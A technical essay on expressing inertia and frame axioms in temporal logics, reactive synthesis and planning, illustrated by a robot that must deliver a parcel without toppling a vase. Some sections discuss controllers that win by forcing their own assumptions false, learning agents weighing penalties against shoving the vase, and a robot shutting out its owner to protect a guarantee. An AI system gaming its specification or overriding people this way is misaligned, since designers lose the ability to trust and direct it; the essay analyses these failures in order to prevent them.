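De Giacomo and Vardi's per-action form already has such a guard, ○A. The guard is false in the last state, so the whole formula is true there. Wherever the guard is true, a next state exists, so ○¬F and ¬○F have the same truth value. De Giacomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. They extend a finite run to an infinite one by adding a repeating "end" state in which every other proposition is false. A formula is "insensitive to infiniteness" if it has the same truth value on the finite run and on its extension. Any formula that concerns only the present and next states has this property once the designer guards it with "some action comes next" and places it under □. An ordinary LTL reasoner can test whether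 any given formula has the property.

De Giacomo and colleagues, however, make a mistake in applying the theorem. Calvanese and colleagues write ordinary effect axioms as □(φ → ○(a → ψ)), meaning that if φ holds now and a is the next action, then ψ holds next. De Giacomo and colleagues class this formula as insensitive because they take it to be equivalent to a guarded version, □(○a → (φ → ○ψ)). The two are equivalent on infinite runs but not on finite ones. In the last state of a finite run, ○(a → ψ) is false, so the original formula requires φ to be false there. For an unconditional effect φ is "true", so no finite run satisfies the formula. For example, the effect of shove becomes □○(shove → ¬Present), which requires every state to have a successor. The guarded version should be used instead.

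The other repair is to add a second "next" operator, called weak next. The formula ●φ means that φ holds in the next state if there is one. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) writes this as Last ∨ ○φ, which is equivalent to ¬○¬φ. The ordinary operator is called strong next. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, writes the weak and strong operators as Xʷ and Xˢ.

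Camacho and colleagues use weak next in a specification for a robot vacuum cleaner. One of its conjuncts is an explanation-closure axiom, by which a room becomes clean only if the robot vacuums it. In their convention, where vac is true in the state that the action leaves, it reads:

□(¬clean ∧ ¬vac → ●¬clean)

An environment assumption written with strong next (○) can fail just because the trace ends. Suppose a controller has to reach its goal only if the environment keeps x true once it has become true. If the designer writes this assumption as □(¬x ∨ ○x), the controller can make it false by stopping while x is true, because the last state has no successor. The controller then doesn't have to reach its goal. Replacing ○x with weak next, ●x, prevents this because ●x is always true in the last state.

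Weak next does not repair a biconditional by simple replacement, though. If every ○ in the original per-fluent formula for Present becomes ●, the left-hand side is always true in the last state and the right-hand side reduces to Present. The vase must then be standing at the end, so the formula excludes the run "tag, discard, pass", which the corridor allows. Camacho and colleagues prove that replacement is sound for assumptions in a "safe" fragment of LTL, where negation may stand only directly in front of a proposition. A biconditional does not have that form until the designer expands it. It is simpler to write separate implications with the fluent's next value under ●:

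- □(Present ∧ ¬((Waste ∧ ○discard) ∨ ○shove) → ●Present)
- □(¬Present → ●¬Present)
- □((Waste ∧ ○discard) ∨ ○shove → ●¬Present)

All three are true in the last state of any finite run, and before that they amount to the successor-state axiom.

### Possible actions in linear time

Because LTL can express only the half of a precondition axiom that rules actions out, Calvanese and colleagues treat an action as possible unless the specification forbids it. If the specification consists only of successor-state axioms, every action is always possible, so the robot can pass through the vase. Adding □(○pass → ¬Present) prevents that as long as the robot knows where the vase is.

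If the initial description instead omits Present, because the robot has not yet looked into the corridor, a program searching for a run that satisfies ◇Delivered can set the missing value either way. It will find the run in which the vase was never there and the robot passes immediately. This run satisfies every formula, but as a plan it works only if the vase happens to be absent. Calvanese and colleagues point out that a causal reading would be even stranger, since passing would then cause the vase to have been removed beforehand.

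Their remedy is to define an action as legal after a given sequence if it is compatible with every history of the fluents that the sequence allows. In one such history the vase is in its place, so pass is not legal, but tag and walk are. This definition compares different runs with the same past, so they state it in an extension of LTL that quantifies over propositions, which requires a lot of computation.

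### The same constraints in CTL

CTL can compare different futures directly, but every "next" needs a path quantifier, and this breaks the formulas above. Simply writing EX for ○ in the closure axiom gives:

AG(Present ∧ EX ¬Present → (Waste ∧ EX discard) ∨ EX shove)

The formula does not require the disappearance and the shove to occur in the same successor state. Since the robot can always shove, EX shove is true in every state, so the formula would hold even in a corridor where tagging the vase destroyed it.

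The change and its explanation therefore have to stand under a single AX. But a condition such as Waste concerns the present state, so it has to stand outside. A closure axiom with conditional exceptions splits into one formula that lists the possible causes, and one for each cause b that enforces its condition φb:

- AG(F → AX(¬F → ⋁b))
- AG((F ∧ ¬φb) → AX(b → F))

For Present, these are:

- AG(Present → AX(¬Present → discard ∨ shove))
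- AG((Present ∧ ¬Waste) → AX(discard → Present))

Shove needs no separate formula, because its condition is always true. The vase has no tag in the initial state, so it must survive a discard. Once it has a tag, the second formula no longer applies, and the vase may disappear.

To show that the split is exact, suppose F changes from true to false in some step. By the list of causes, some listed action b occurred. If φb had been false, F would have stayed true by the formula for b, so φb held and the change has a proper explanation. Conversely, suppose every loss of F has a proper explanation. Then the list of causes holds. If b occurs while φb is false, b does not explain a loss of F, and neither does anything else, because no other action occurs in that step. So F stays true, as the formula for b requires.

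The last step of this argument fails if two actions can happen at once. Suppose one robot discards the untagged vase while another shoves it. The shove explains why the vase is gone, so the original closure axiom is satisfied. The formula for discard is violated, because it requires an untagged vase to survive any step that includes a discard. With simultaneous actions the split is thus too strict, though never too lenient. A designer who needs such actions can instead write one formula for each combination of conditions:

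- AG((Present ∧ ¬Waste) → AX(¬Present → shove))
- AG((Present ∧ Waste) → AX(¬Present → shove ∨ discard))

These are exact in either case, but each further condition can double their number.

CTL formulas also need the action propositions. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) obtains them within the situation calculus by adding a fluent for each action that records whether that action was the last one performed. For shove, the successor-state axiom is Last-shove(do(a, s)) ≡ a = shove. This axiom has no inertia, so the next action overwrites the record. Two states in which the vase and the parcel are the same now count as different if their last actions differ.

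### Possibility and restoration in branching time

With EX, both halves of the precondition fit into one formula, AG(EX pass ≡ ¬Present). De Giacomo and colleagues check properties of this kind for a warehouse robot. The warehouse has a shipping dock and several storage locations, and each holds at most one item. If there is an item at the dock, the robot can always clear it with its next action. The robot cannot always clear a storage location in one action, because every other place may be full. It then has to ship the item at the dock before moving the stored item there, which takes two actions. A single run cannot establish such properties, because they concern actions that the robot may never take.

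They also verify that the robot can always eventually empty the warehouse, a property of the form AG EF. The corresponding formula for the vase, AG EF Present, would become true in the corridor if an extra action, replace, always let the robot put the vase back. The run "shove, pass" is the same with or without this action, so every LTL formula has the same value on that run in both corridors. LTL therefore cannot express that the damage was reversible.

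A designer who uses AG EF Present in a task must decide which tree it describes. In the tree of everything the robot could do, the formula describes the corridor, and no plan can change whether it holds. The tree of what the robot will do under a fixed plan has only one path, so there EF Present means that the vase actually returns. To require that the robot never enter a state from which it could not restore the vase, the designer can combine the two logics. A model checker (a program that tests a model against temporal formulas) first labels every state in the full tree where EF Present holds as Restorable. The task then becomes ◇Delivered ∧ □Restorable, which permits the shove if replace is available and doesn't require the robot to put the vase back.

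### How planners and model checkers keep a value unchanged

Planning languages usually have inertia built in. In PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, an action's effect lists only what changes. *FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals* (Fuggitti, 2020) illustrates this with the Tower of Hanoi. Moving a disc has four effects, which concern the disc, the place it leaves and the place it reaches. The other discs stay put without a formula requiring it, because the transition relation the planner derives from the description includes the frame assumptions.

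This built-in inertia covers only the model of the world, so the designer still has to put an inertia conjunct on the robot's conduct into the goal. Fuggitti's definition of an LTLf goal allows both fluents and actions, but the tool he describes accepts only fluents. A designer using it would need to record the last action in a fluent, as the warehouse paper does.

Planners based on model checking often work backwards from the goal, and they can build inertia into the backward step. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals based on alpha-CTL* (dos Santos, de Barros and colleagues, 2025) uses a branching-time logic with actions in its semantics. To find the states from which an action reaches a given set, its planner combines the description of that set with the action's effects, then removes only the propositions that the action changes. For example, if the target is ¬Present ∧ ¬Waste and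 the action is shove, which changes only Present, the planner removes Present and keeps ¬Waste. This is correct without a frame axiom for Waste, because a shove reaches the target from exactly those states in which the vase has no tag.

Goals in this planner consist of a condition to reach and a condition to maintain along the way. The implemented version requires both to be free of temporal operators, so the inertia conjunct, which compares two successive states, cannot be used directly. It can be encoded with a new fluent, Disturbed, which becomes true when the robot shoves a vase that is in its place and stays true from then on. Maintaining ¬Disturbed until Delivered then permits the detour and the tagged discard but not the shove.

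Model-checker languages tend to leave inertia to the designer. In NuSMV's *ASSIGN declarations*, an assignment to next(x) fixes the value of x in the next state. A variable without such an assignment, or any other constraint on its next value, can change arbitrarily at every step. For the vase, the designer could write:

```
next(present) := case
  action = shove            : FALSE;
  action = discard & waste  : FALSE;
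  TRUE                      : present;
esac;
```

The program uses the first line whose condition is true. Together, the lines form the successor-state axiom for Present, and the line beginning with TRUE expresses its inertia. The variable action always has exactly one of the five action names as its value, so no further conjuncts are needed to ensure that exactly one action occurs per step. The variable names the action about to happen, as in Camacho and colleagues' convention.

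The last line is easy to get wrong. In an example from the NuSMV tutorial, a ready system becomes busy when it receives a request, and in all other cases its next value can be either ready or busy, written {ready, busy}. The corresponding line for the vase, TRUE : {TRUE, FALSE}, would let the vase vanish or reappear at any step without a shove or a discard.

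## Deciding whether the formula describes the world or binds the agent

The explanation-closure axiom for the vase and the inertia conjunct that protects it differ only in their lists of exceptions:

- □(Present ∧ ○¬Present → (Waste ∧ ○discard) ∨ ○shove)
- □(Present ∧ ○¬Present → Waste ∧ ○discard)

The formula that mentions shove is a description that lists every way the vase can leave its place. The formula without shove is a requirement that lists only the ways the household accepts. The notation doesn't mark this difference, but the designer responds differently when a run breaks each formula. If a cat knocks the vase over, the description was false, and the designer adds the cat to it. If the robot shoves the vase, the robot has failed, and the designer leaves the requirement unchanged.

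A demand constrains the robot only if its list omits an action that the description's list includes. In the corridor, that action is shove, which always removes a standing vase, so the two formulas and the effect axiom for shove together amount to □(Present → ¬○shove), "never shove a vase that is in its place". The robot needs the description to work this out because the demand alone does not specify which of the robot's actions make a vase disappear.

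Confusing a description of the world with a constraint on the agent can do harm. Suppose the designer removes shove from the list of actions that move the vase, then uses the remaining actions to build the successor-state axiom in the planner's model. In that model, a shoved vase stays where it is. The planner will no longer shove the vase to clear the way, but a plan that includes a shove for some other reason will look harmless, and the shove will break the vase in the real corridor.

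### Why a demand keeps only the closure half

For a tagged vase, the effect half of the successor-state axiom is □(Waste ∧ ○discard → ○¬Present). Used as a description, this lets the robot predict that discarding a tagged vase removes it, but used as a demand, it makes the robot responsible for that result. If the gripper slips and the vase stays put, the closure half still holds because nothing changed, but the effect half is false, so the robot has violated its task by attempting something the task allows. A controller that must rule out every violation would have to avoid discarding tagged vases.

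Actions on real robots fail often enough that engineers separate the command from its result. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, generate supervisors for robots whose capabilities each report an outcome. Motion planning can fail because someone closed a door, and perception can fail because a camera broke. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, built one controller that waited two seconds after each command, long enough for the fork to finish moving. When they ran it without the delay, the forklift drove over cargo it was supposed to have lifted. Their other version has a separate signal, liftAck, which indicates that the motor has finished.

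Effects therefore belong among the designer's beliefs about the world, and those beliefs are provisional. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) lets an automatic repair rewrite the expected results of a robot's skills, but not the "hard" assumptions. If a result matters in itself, the designer can put it in the goal. ◇Delivered requires that a delivery eventually happen, whereas an effect axiom for the pass action would require every attempt to succeed.

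The closure half also has two directions, one limiting how a fact can become true and the other how it can become false, and a requirement on the agent rarely needs both. In the corridor, a missing vase never comes back, so a formula that rules out its return describes the corridor correctly. As a requirement, the same formula would forbid the robot to return the vase if it later became able to.

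Software engineers faced the same choice in the 1990s. They commonly specify a procedure by a precondition and a postcondition, but a postcondition such as "the student is enrolled in the course" also holds after a procedure that enrols the student and empties every other course. Alexander Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter (1995), in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*, observed that ruling out such side effects separately for each procedure makes specifications long and hard to change. They instead proposed explanation-closure axioms, which state that if a value has changed, one of the listed procedures must have run under the listed conditions. They gave an algorithm that generates these axioms from the preconditions and postconditions of specifications written in a restricted language. They also saw an advantage in using the axioms to notice what a specification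 leaves unsaid.

These axioms look like Reiter's descriptions of the world, but they are requirements on the implementer. If a programmer writes an enrolment procedure that empties other courses, the code is wrong, not the axiom. This requirement is comparatively easy to meet when the implementer writes every procedure that can change the data. It is harder to meet for a robot that shares its corridor with cats and people, because they can change things too.

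### What each place does with a violation

A designer can put the conjunct in several places, and each treats a violation differently.

| Place | Use | If a run breaks the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's model | description | The planner never considers the run. If it happens anyway, the plan rests on a false prediction. |
| Synthesis assumption | description | The controller no longer has to keep its guarantees. |
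| Synthesis guarantee | demand | A correct controller prevents this while the assumptions hold. If no controller can, synthesis fails. |
| Automaton with a penalty | demand | The learning agent loses reward. |
| Automaton with a block | demand | The block stops the action beforehand. |

In a planner, a formula that describes the world belongs in the model, and one that binds the agent belongs in the goal. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) uses a model that makes this division explicit. In each state the agent chooses a possible action, the environment chooses a possible reaction to it, and the two choices together determine the next state. For a nudge, the possible reactions would be "topple" and "miss". A true list of causes constrains the reactions and the next state, while a list of accepted causes becomes part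 of the goal.

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". The specification is realizable if some controller keeps the guarantees against every environment behaviour that the assumptions permit. If the environment violates an assumption, the controller no longer has to keep the guarantees. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) point out in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that the controller may then behave arbitrarily. Suppose the robot's specification assumes that only a discard or a shove can remove the vase. If a cat removes it, the specification no longer requires the robot to deliver the parcel or to spare anything else in the corridor.

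A learning agent is given rewards instead of a specification to satisfy. It acts in a decision process, which defines the probabilities of the next states and the reward for each state and action. To add the conjunct, the designer can run a small automaton alongside this process. The automaton starts in a state called "intact" and moves to "violated" at any step where the vase disappears without a tagged vase being discarded. The agent learns from the combined state of the corridor and the automaton.

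With a penalty, the agent loses reward when the automaton enters "violated". Suppose a delivery earns 10 and each step subtracts 1. Shoving the vase and passing earns 8, tagging and discarding it before passing earns 7, and the detour earns 5. With a penalty of 0.5, shoving is still the best plan. Any penalty above 1 stops the shoving, but the agent then tags and discards the vase, which the conjunct permits. A penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. If an action topples the vase one time in ten, a penalty of 4 reduces the expected reward by only 0.4. The designer must also decide whether "violated" is permanent. If it is, the agent is penalized only once, and after toppling one vase it has no reason to spare the next one monitored by the same automaton. Returning the automaton to "intact" after each penalty avoids this.

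To block violations instead, the designer uses a shield, which checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that could lead to a violation. In the corridor, the shield would block every shove while the vase is in its place. A shield has to keep the conjunct true whatever the environment does, so realizability is a question for a shield just as it is for a synthesized controller.

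### Who may constrain the next values

Synthesis from full LTL takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Many tools therefore accept only the fragment Generalized Reactivity of rank 1 (GR(1)), for which synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states. Assumptions and guarantees in GR(1) can be conditions on the initial state, safety conditions □ψ (where ψ relates the present state to the next), or liveness conditions □◇ψ. The inertia conjunct is already a safety condition. The goal ◇Delivered has to be rewritten as □◇Delivered, which is equivalent in the corridor because a delivered parcel stays delivered.

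GR(1) also divides the propositions between two players. The environment controls the inputs, which here are the fluents the robot reads from its sensors. The controller sets the outputs, which are the robot's actions. At each step the environment chooses the next inputs, and the controller sees them before choosing the next outputs. So a guarantee may mention the next values of both inputs and outputs, but a safety assumption may mention the next values of inputs only, because the environment cannot respond to a move the controller has not yet made.

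This rule affects both formulas at the head of the section. The description contains ○discard and ○shove, which are next outputs, so a GR(1) tool rejects it as an assumption. The tool accepts the demand as a guarantee, but the order of moves makes the demand too weak. Suppose a cat knocks over a vase that carries the tag. The controller detects that the vase is gone and only then chooses the next output. If it chooses discard, the formula is true, because discard holds in the state where the vase is first missing. An action chosen after the change then counts as the cause of that change.

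The other convention for action propositions, which Camacho and colleagues use, solves both problems. There an action is true in the state that it leaves, so the robot commits itself before the environment answers:

- Assumption: □(Present ∧ ○¬Present → (Waste ∧ discard) ∨ shove)
- Guarantee: □(Present ∧ ○¬Present → Waste ∧ discard)

The formulas below follow this convention for the robot's actions.

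Maoz and Ringert (2019) return to the forklift in *Spectra*, a specification language for GR(1) synthesis, and use inertia in three ways. First, they assume that the station sensor's reading does not change while both motors are stopped. Second, they assume that liftAck becomes true only if the forklift was waiting for it, which is closure without an effect. Third, they track whether the forklift is carrying cargo with a "monitor", a variable that records something no sensor reports. Its value changes when an acknowledgement arrives and otherwise stays the same.

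A monitor's formulas must give it exactly one value at every step and must not restrict any other variable. The full successor-state axiom, including the half that states effects, suits a monitor well because nothing else can change the monitor's value and no action on it can fail. But a monitor only keeps a record, so preventing an action requires a separate guarantee. After the controller in an early experiment destroyed the forklift's lifting mechanism by lifting cargo when it had already lifted some, Maoz and Ringert added a monitor and a guarantee that the forklift never lifts while the monitor shows cargo.

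A specification language can also assign inertia to the right player automatically. In Filippidis, Murray and Holzmann's *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016), each variable has an owner and keeps its value unless the designer declares it "free". The compiler generates a formula under which the variable stays the same unless the program has just taken a step that may change it. This is explanation closure with program steps as the causes. The formula becomes an assumption for the environment's variables and a guarantee for the controller's.

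### Changes that the robot does not make

The vase is not the robot's own variable, so a guarantee about it can fail through no action of the robot. Let cat be an input that is true when a cat has just knocked the vase over. The description then needs a third cause, which a GR(1) assumption may include because cat is an input:

□(Present ∧ ○¬Present → (Waste ∧ discard) ∨ shove ∨ ○cat)

If discard remains the only exception in the guarantee, the specification is unrealizable, because the cat can strike at the first step whatever the robot does. The designer learns this before the robot moves. A synthesis tool can also produce a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation against any controller.

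The failure is harder to notice if the robot can prevent the change. Suppose the robot has time to close a door and keep the cat out. The specification is now realizable, so the tool reports no error, and the controller shuts the door. It would also shut out the owner, who has come to move the vase to another room. The guarantee covers any change to the vase, whatever causes it, so the robot must prevent every change that is not among the exceptions. A learning agent that is penalized for such changes learns to do the same if closing the door reduces its reward by less than the penalties would.

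The usual repair is to add the environment's events to the exceptions:

□(Present ∧ ○¬Present → (Waste ∧ discard) ∨ ○cat)

Now every true cause of the change is either an exception or an action the robot can avoid, so the conjunct is realizable on its own. By the assumption, any disappearance has one of three causes, and if the robot never shoves a standing vase, only the two permitted causes remain. This doesn't guarantee that the robot can also reach its goal, but in the corridor it can, by taking the detour.

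Maoz and Ringert had to make a similar repair to the forklift's main goal. They wanted the forklift to keep delivering cargo forever, but anyone can press the emergency button or put obstacles in its path. The guarantee therefore requires that, infinitely often, the forklift drops cargo, the button is pressed, or an obstacle blocks the way.

The added exception works only if the robot can tell that the cat was responsible. It is also slightly too broad, because it allows every disappearance in a step in which the cat strikes, even if the robot shoved the vase in the same step. A designer who cannot accept this, or whose robot cannot see the cat, can constrain the action directly with □(Present → ¬shove). Nobody else can make the robot violate that formula, but the designer has to know in advance which actions do damage, whereas the inertia conjunct also covers damage by actions nobody thought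 to forbid.

The designer can ask for less than a guarantee instead of changing the exceptions. De Giacomo and colleagues let the designer give a series of objectives, each stricter than the one before. At every point, their strategies guarantee the strictest objective that the agent can enforce and keep stricter ones possible in case the environment cooperates. Suppose the first objective is ◇Delivered and the second is ◇Delivered together with the unrepaired inertia conjunct, with the last action recorded as a fluent. The robot cannot enforce the second objective while the cat is around, but a shove would make it impossible to satisfy. So the robot takes the detour, which satisfies both objectives if the cat stays away. Such strategies always exist, and the computation needed to find them grows only quadratically with the number of objectives. The problem with the door remains, because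 the robot has a reason to close it if doing so makes the stricter objective enforceable.

### Assumptions that the controller can break

Since a broken assumption releases the controller, a controller that can break one itself can satisfy the specification without doing its task.

An inertia conjunct in the wrong place creates exactly this opportunity. Suppose a designer who wants to protect the vase lists the demand among the assumptions, next to the effect axiom for shove:

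- □(Present ∧ ○¬Present → Waste ∧ discard)
- □(shove → ○¬Present)

The robot starts by shoving the untagged vase. The effect axiom requires the vase to be gone in the next state, while the other assumption requires it to still be there. The environment has no permitted move, so the controller wins. The specification is satisfied even though the vase is broken and the parcel is undelivered. Without the effect axiom, the controller would treat a shove as harmless, and the other assumption would fail the first time the robot shoved a real vase.

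True assumptions can combine to the same effect. The forklift's station reading does stay the same while the motors are stopped. If the specification also assumed that the forklift always eventually reaches a station, a controller could make the two assumptions impossible to satisfy together by staying stopped between stations. Making the second assumption conditional on what the controller does avoids this. Maoz and Ringert assume, for example, that a loaded forklift going forward eventually finds a station unless it stops or reverses.

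Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, give an example with two robots. The primary robot has to travel back and forth between two cells. To prevent livelock, in which a run continues forever without progress, the designer assumes that when the robots are next to each other and the primary one stays put, the secondary one eventually moves. From some positions, however, the primary robot can trap the secondary one, which makes the assumption false and means the primary robot no longer has to travel. Ehlers and Raman weaken the assumption so that it is also satisfied whenever the robot is in the top row. The specification remains realizable, and the controller can no longer force a violation from any position.

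GR(1) tools give some protection by using a strict form of the implication. The controller must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions, so it cannot break a guarantee first to make an assumption fail later. This does not help in the example with the misplaced demand, because the robot breaks no guarantee when it shoves the vase.

The remaining cases can be checked with a simple test from Ehlers and Raman, who add an unsatisfiable guarantee, □◇false, and solve the synthesis problem again. If the controller still wins from some position, it can force the environment to break an assumption from there. Conner and colleagues run a version of this test before synthesis. Their tool reports whether the controller can force the violation from every permitted start or only from some later state, and can reduce the assumptions to a smallest set responsible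 for it. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) instead gives a synthesis algorithm that excludes strategies that win by preventing the environment from fulfilling its assumptions.

A controller can also fail to finish its task even when its specification looks correct. Conner and colleagues compared two methods of specifying robots that retry failed actions, in four domains that included a coffee maker and a quadcopter. One method, combined with a memory of which completions were still outstanding, produced realizable specifications whose controllers could enter a cycle from which the goal was unreachable. The team therefore checks every synthesized controller for deadlocks and such cycles, and does not turn a controller into an executable program if it has either.

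### Diagnosing and repairing a specification

Checking realizability is often fast enough to repeat after every change. For the larger of Maoz and Ringert's forklift specifications, with 9 assumptions and 14 guarantees, the check took 0.7 seconds on an ordinary laptop. A designer who adds inertia conjuncts one at a time can rerun the check after each one to see which makes the specification unrealizable.

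*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of explanation for how the environment forces a violation, for shields whose variables can be numbers. An unconditional explanation is a fixed series of environment moves that wins whatever the system does. In the paper's example, the environment sets x and the system sets y. If x is below 5, y must be above 9 three steps later, but if x is 10 at that later step, y must also be below 10. With whole numbers, the environment wins by setting x below 5 and then to 10 three steps later, because y cannot be both above 9 and below 10. A conditional explanation lets the environment's moves depend on what the system has done. In the corridor, a cat that strikes at once gives an unconditional explanation, and a cat that waits until the robot has left on the detour gives a conditional one. Every unrealizable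 safety specification has a conditional explanation of some length.

Realizable specifications need checking too, and Ehlers and Raman describe several quick tests. Removing an assumption shows whether the specification depends on it. Fixing an output at "false" shows whether the controller ever needs it. If the corridor specification is still realizable with shove fixed at "false", banning shoves does not put the delivery at risk. A third test counts how many temporary violations of an assumption the controller can tolerate. Ehlers and Raman expected the answer to be one for a delivery robot that had to avoid an obstacle, but the tool reported five. The designer had forgotten to require the robot to repeatedly become ready for new orders, so it could avoid most of the work.

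Some violations appear only after deployment, when the environment does something the assumptions exclude. Georgescu and colleagues start from a record of such behaviour and look for a new specification that permits it. They weaken the assumptions, and weaken the guarantees only as far as realizability requires. Their main example is an arbiter that grants two devices access to a shared bus. The designer assumed that the arbiter is always active and guaranteed that an inactive arbiter grants nothing, but the arbiter became inactive. An earlier repair method discarded both the assumption and the guarantee. Georgescu and colleagues note that assuming only that the arbiter always eventually becomes active again keeps every guarantee.

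They also prefer the repair with stronger guarantees when two repairs make the same assumptions, and the one with stronger assumptions when the guarantees are the same. They prefer stronger assumptions, even though weaker ones seem to make a controller more robust, because one observed violation is poor evidence about what else the environment might do. If the designer weakens the assumptions in the wrong direction, the next violation can force them to give up guarantees.

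Suppose the original description listed only discard and shove, and the robot then sees the cat knock the vase over. Under the rules, the better repair is to add ○cat to the lists in both the description and the inertia guarantee. Deleting both formulas would also permit the observed run, but adding ○cat leaves them stronger, whereas deletion leaves the vase unprotected. Adding ○cat only to the description would make the guarantee unrealizable.

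In their case studies, Georgescu and colleagues found repairs that kept all the original guarantees. That will not always be possible, and logic cannot always decide which guarantee to weaken. In their example, a mine's pump should run when the water is high but must stay off when there is methane. If both happen at once, one guarantee has to be weakened. Choosing which one requires knowing that methane explodes, and the formulas don't include that fact. Georgescu and colleagues therefore return both repairs and leave the choice to someone who knows the mine. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) also starts from objectives that a controller cannot guarantee together, but it leaves the formulas unchanged and optimizes what the controller achieves. Some of its strategies exploit how the environment has behaved instead of always preparing for the worst.

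Language models are starting to do parts of this work. *INPROVF* (2025) uses them to repair robot controllers after the environment violates a safety assumption. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), large reasoning models outperform dedicated synthesis tools. A model checker can verify a proposed controller one guarantee at a time, each under the full set of assumptions. This helps when a task has many inertia conjuncts, because a failed check identifies the fluent that the controller does not protect. To verify a claim that no controller exists, the checker confirms, one assumption at a time, that the proposed environment strategy satisfies the assumption and still violates some guarantee.

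## How large the formula becomes and how to keep it small

The corridor has only three fluents and five actions, so a designer can write out every formula by hand. Suppose the robot now serves a whole building, described by 40 fluents and 25 actions. Classical frame axioms need up to one conjunct, such as □(○tag → (Present ≡ ○Present)), for each action-fluent pair, or up to 1,000 in total. Explanation closure needs two conjuncts per fluent, one for each direction of change, which makes 80 regardless of the number of actions. Ruling out simultaneous actions takes one exclusion for each pair of actions, or 25 × 24 / 2 = 300.

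These counts assume that no action takes arguments. Suppose one of the 25 actions is carry(x, p, q), which moves object x from place p to place q, and the vocabulary contains ten names for objects and places. Grounding this action produces up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 instances, so with the other 24 the specification has up to 1,024 actions.

| | Corridor | Building, 25 actions | Building, 1,024 ground actions |
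|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent-action pairs | 15 | 1,000 | 40,960 |
| Closure conjuncts | 6 | 80 | 80 |
| Pairwise exclusions | 10 | 300 | 523,776 |

The table keeps the number of fluents at 40. A fluent with two arguments, such as At(x, p), would ground into 100 propositions and need 200 closure conjuncts. The lists inside the conjuncts grow too. At(vase, hall) can become false through carry(vase, hall, q) for any of the ten values of q, so its list gains ten entries. If every carry action drains the battery, the list for "the battery is full" gains a thousand entries.

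Many of these instances make no sense, such as carrying the hall from the vase to the vase. If four of the ten names are movable objects and six are places, and the robot never carries anything from a place to itself, only 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 instances remain. The specification then has 144 actions and 10,296 exclusions.

### Where Reiter's saving goes

Reiter's variable a ranges over all actions, so the single expression ∃q(a = carry(vase, hall, q)) covers ten instances. The 25 action names need 300 inequalities, and one more axiom states that two carry actions are equal only if their arguments are equal. Because do(a, s) contains exactly one action, these 301 axioms replace all 523,776 exclusions.

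LTL has no such variable, so the per-action form again needs one conjunct per pair. The per-fluent form still has few conjuncts but must list the actions one by one, so its length depends on how many actions can change each fluent. Suppose each of the original 25 actions changes three fluents, always in the same direction. The lists then have 75 entries in total, and the 80 closure conjuncts contain 80 × 2 + 75 = 235 literals. A literal here is a proposition or its negation, with or without ○. The frame axioms for the 925 unaffected pairs contain 925 × 2 × 3 = 5,550 literals, because each pair needs a three-literal axiom for each truth value.

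This advantage depends on actions having few effects. Kautz, McAllester and Selman (1996), in *Encoding Plans in Propositional Logic*, found that closure axioms give fewer but longer clauses than classical frame axioms, with the same total size in the worst case. They expected smaller formulas in practice, because usually only a few actions can explain a given change.

In *Explaining Explanation Closure*, Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas (1996) dispute Schubert's view that people generally have to write closure axioms by hand. They also dispute the claim that these axioms have advantages over circumscription, a non-monotonic method that assumes a predicate holds in as few cases as the premises allow. They do not dispute that the axioms are succinct. Their own logic, PMON, has a single no-change axiom for all fluents: a fluent changes from one time to the next only if some action "occludes"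 it, meaning that the action may change it then. Circumscribing the occlusion predicate yields an ordinary first-order definition, which a program can derive from the actions' effects. For the Yale shooting problem, the definition has three entries. Loading affects whether the gun is loaded, and firing a loaded gun affects both that and whether the turkey is alive.

PMON therefore saves the designer the work of writing the lists and also handles actions with uncertain outcomes, but it does not make the lists shorter. The number of axioms is a poor measure of size, because the building needs 40 successor-state axioms, 80 closure axioms, or one PMON axiom and one definition, and each version has to contain the same 75 entries.

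### Eight encodings from 1997

The first large measurements came from planning by propositional satisfiability (SAT), where a program searches for truth values that make a formula true and reads the plan off them. These formulas fix the number of steps in advance and repeat every axiom for each step, whereas LTL states each axiom once, using □. Within a step, the encoding choices are the same. Kautz and colleagues report that a systematic solver at the time needed six hours for a formula with 2,800 variables, and a randomized one needed 15 minutes for 6,700. Actions with three or more arguments generally made the direct translation infeasible.

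Ernst, Millstein and Weld (1997), in *Automatic SAT-Compilation of Planning Problems*, built a compiler that could translate the same planning problem in eight ways. It combined either classical or explanatory frame axioms (their name for explanation closure) with one of four representations of actions. For the building, the four representations look like this:

| Representation | carry(vase, hall, attic) | Propositions for all 1,024 actions |
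|---|---|---|
| Regular | one proposition of its own | 1,024 |
| Simply split | Carry1(vase) ∧ Carry2(hall) ∧ Carry3(attic) | 54 |
| Overloaded split | Act(carry) ∧ Arg1(vase) ∧ Arg2(hall) ∧ Arg3(attic) | 55 |
| Bitwise | a number in binary | 10 |

In theory, explanatory frame axioms are no more compact than classical ones. With F fluents and A ground actions, the regular representation takes on the order of FA literals per step with classical axioms and FA + A² with explanatory ones, where the A² term comes from the exclusions. The bitwise representation needs no exclusions, but its explanatory version can grow exponentially with the number of actions. SAT solvers take as input a conjunction of clauses, each a disjunction of literals. A closure list written in bits is a disjunction of conjunctions, and converting it produces one clause for each way of picking one bit from each action. A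 list of four actions with five bits each can become 5⁴ = 625 clauses.

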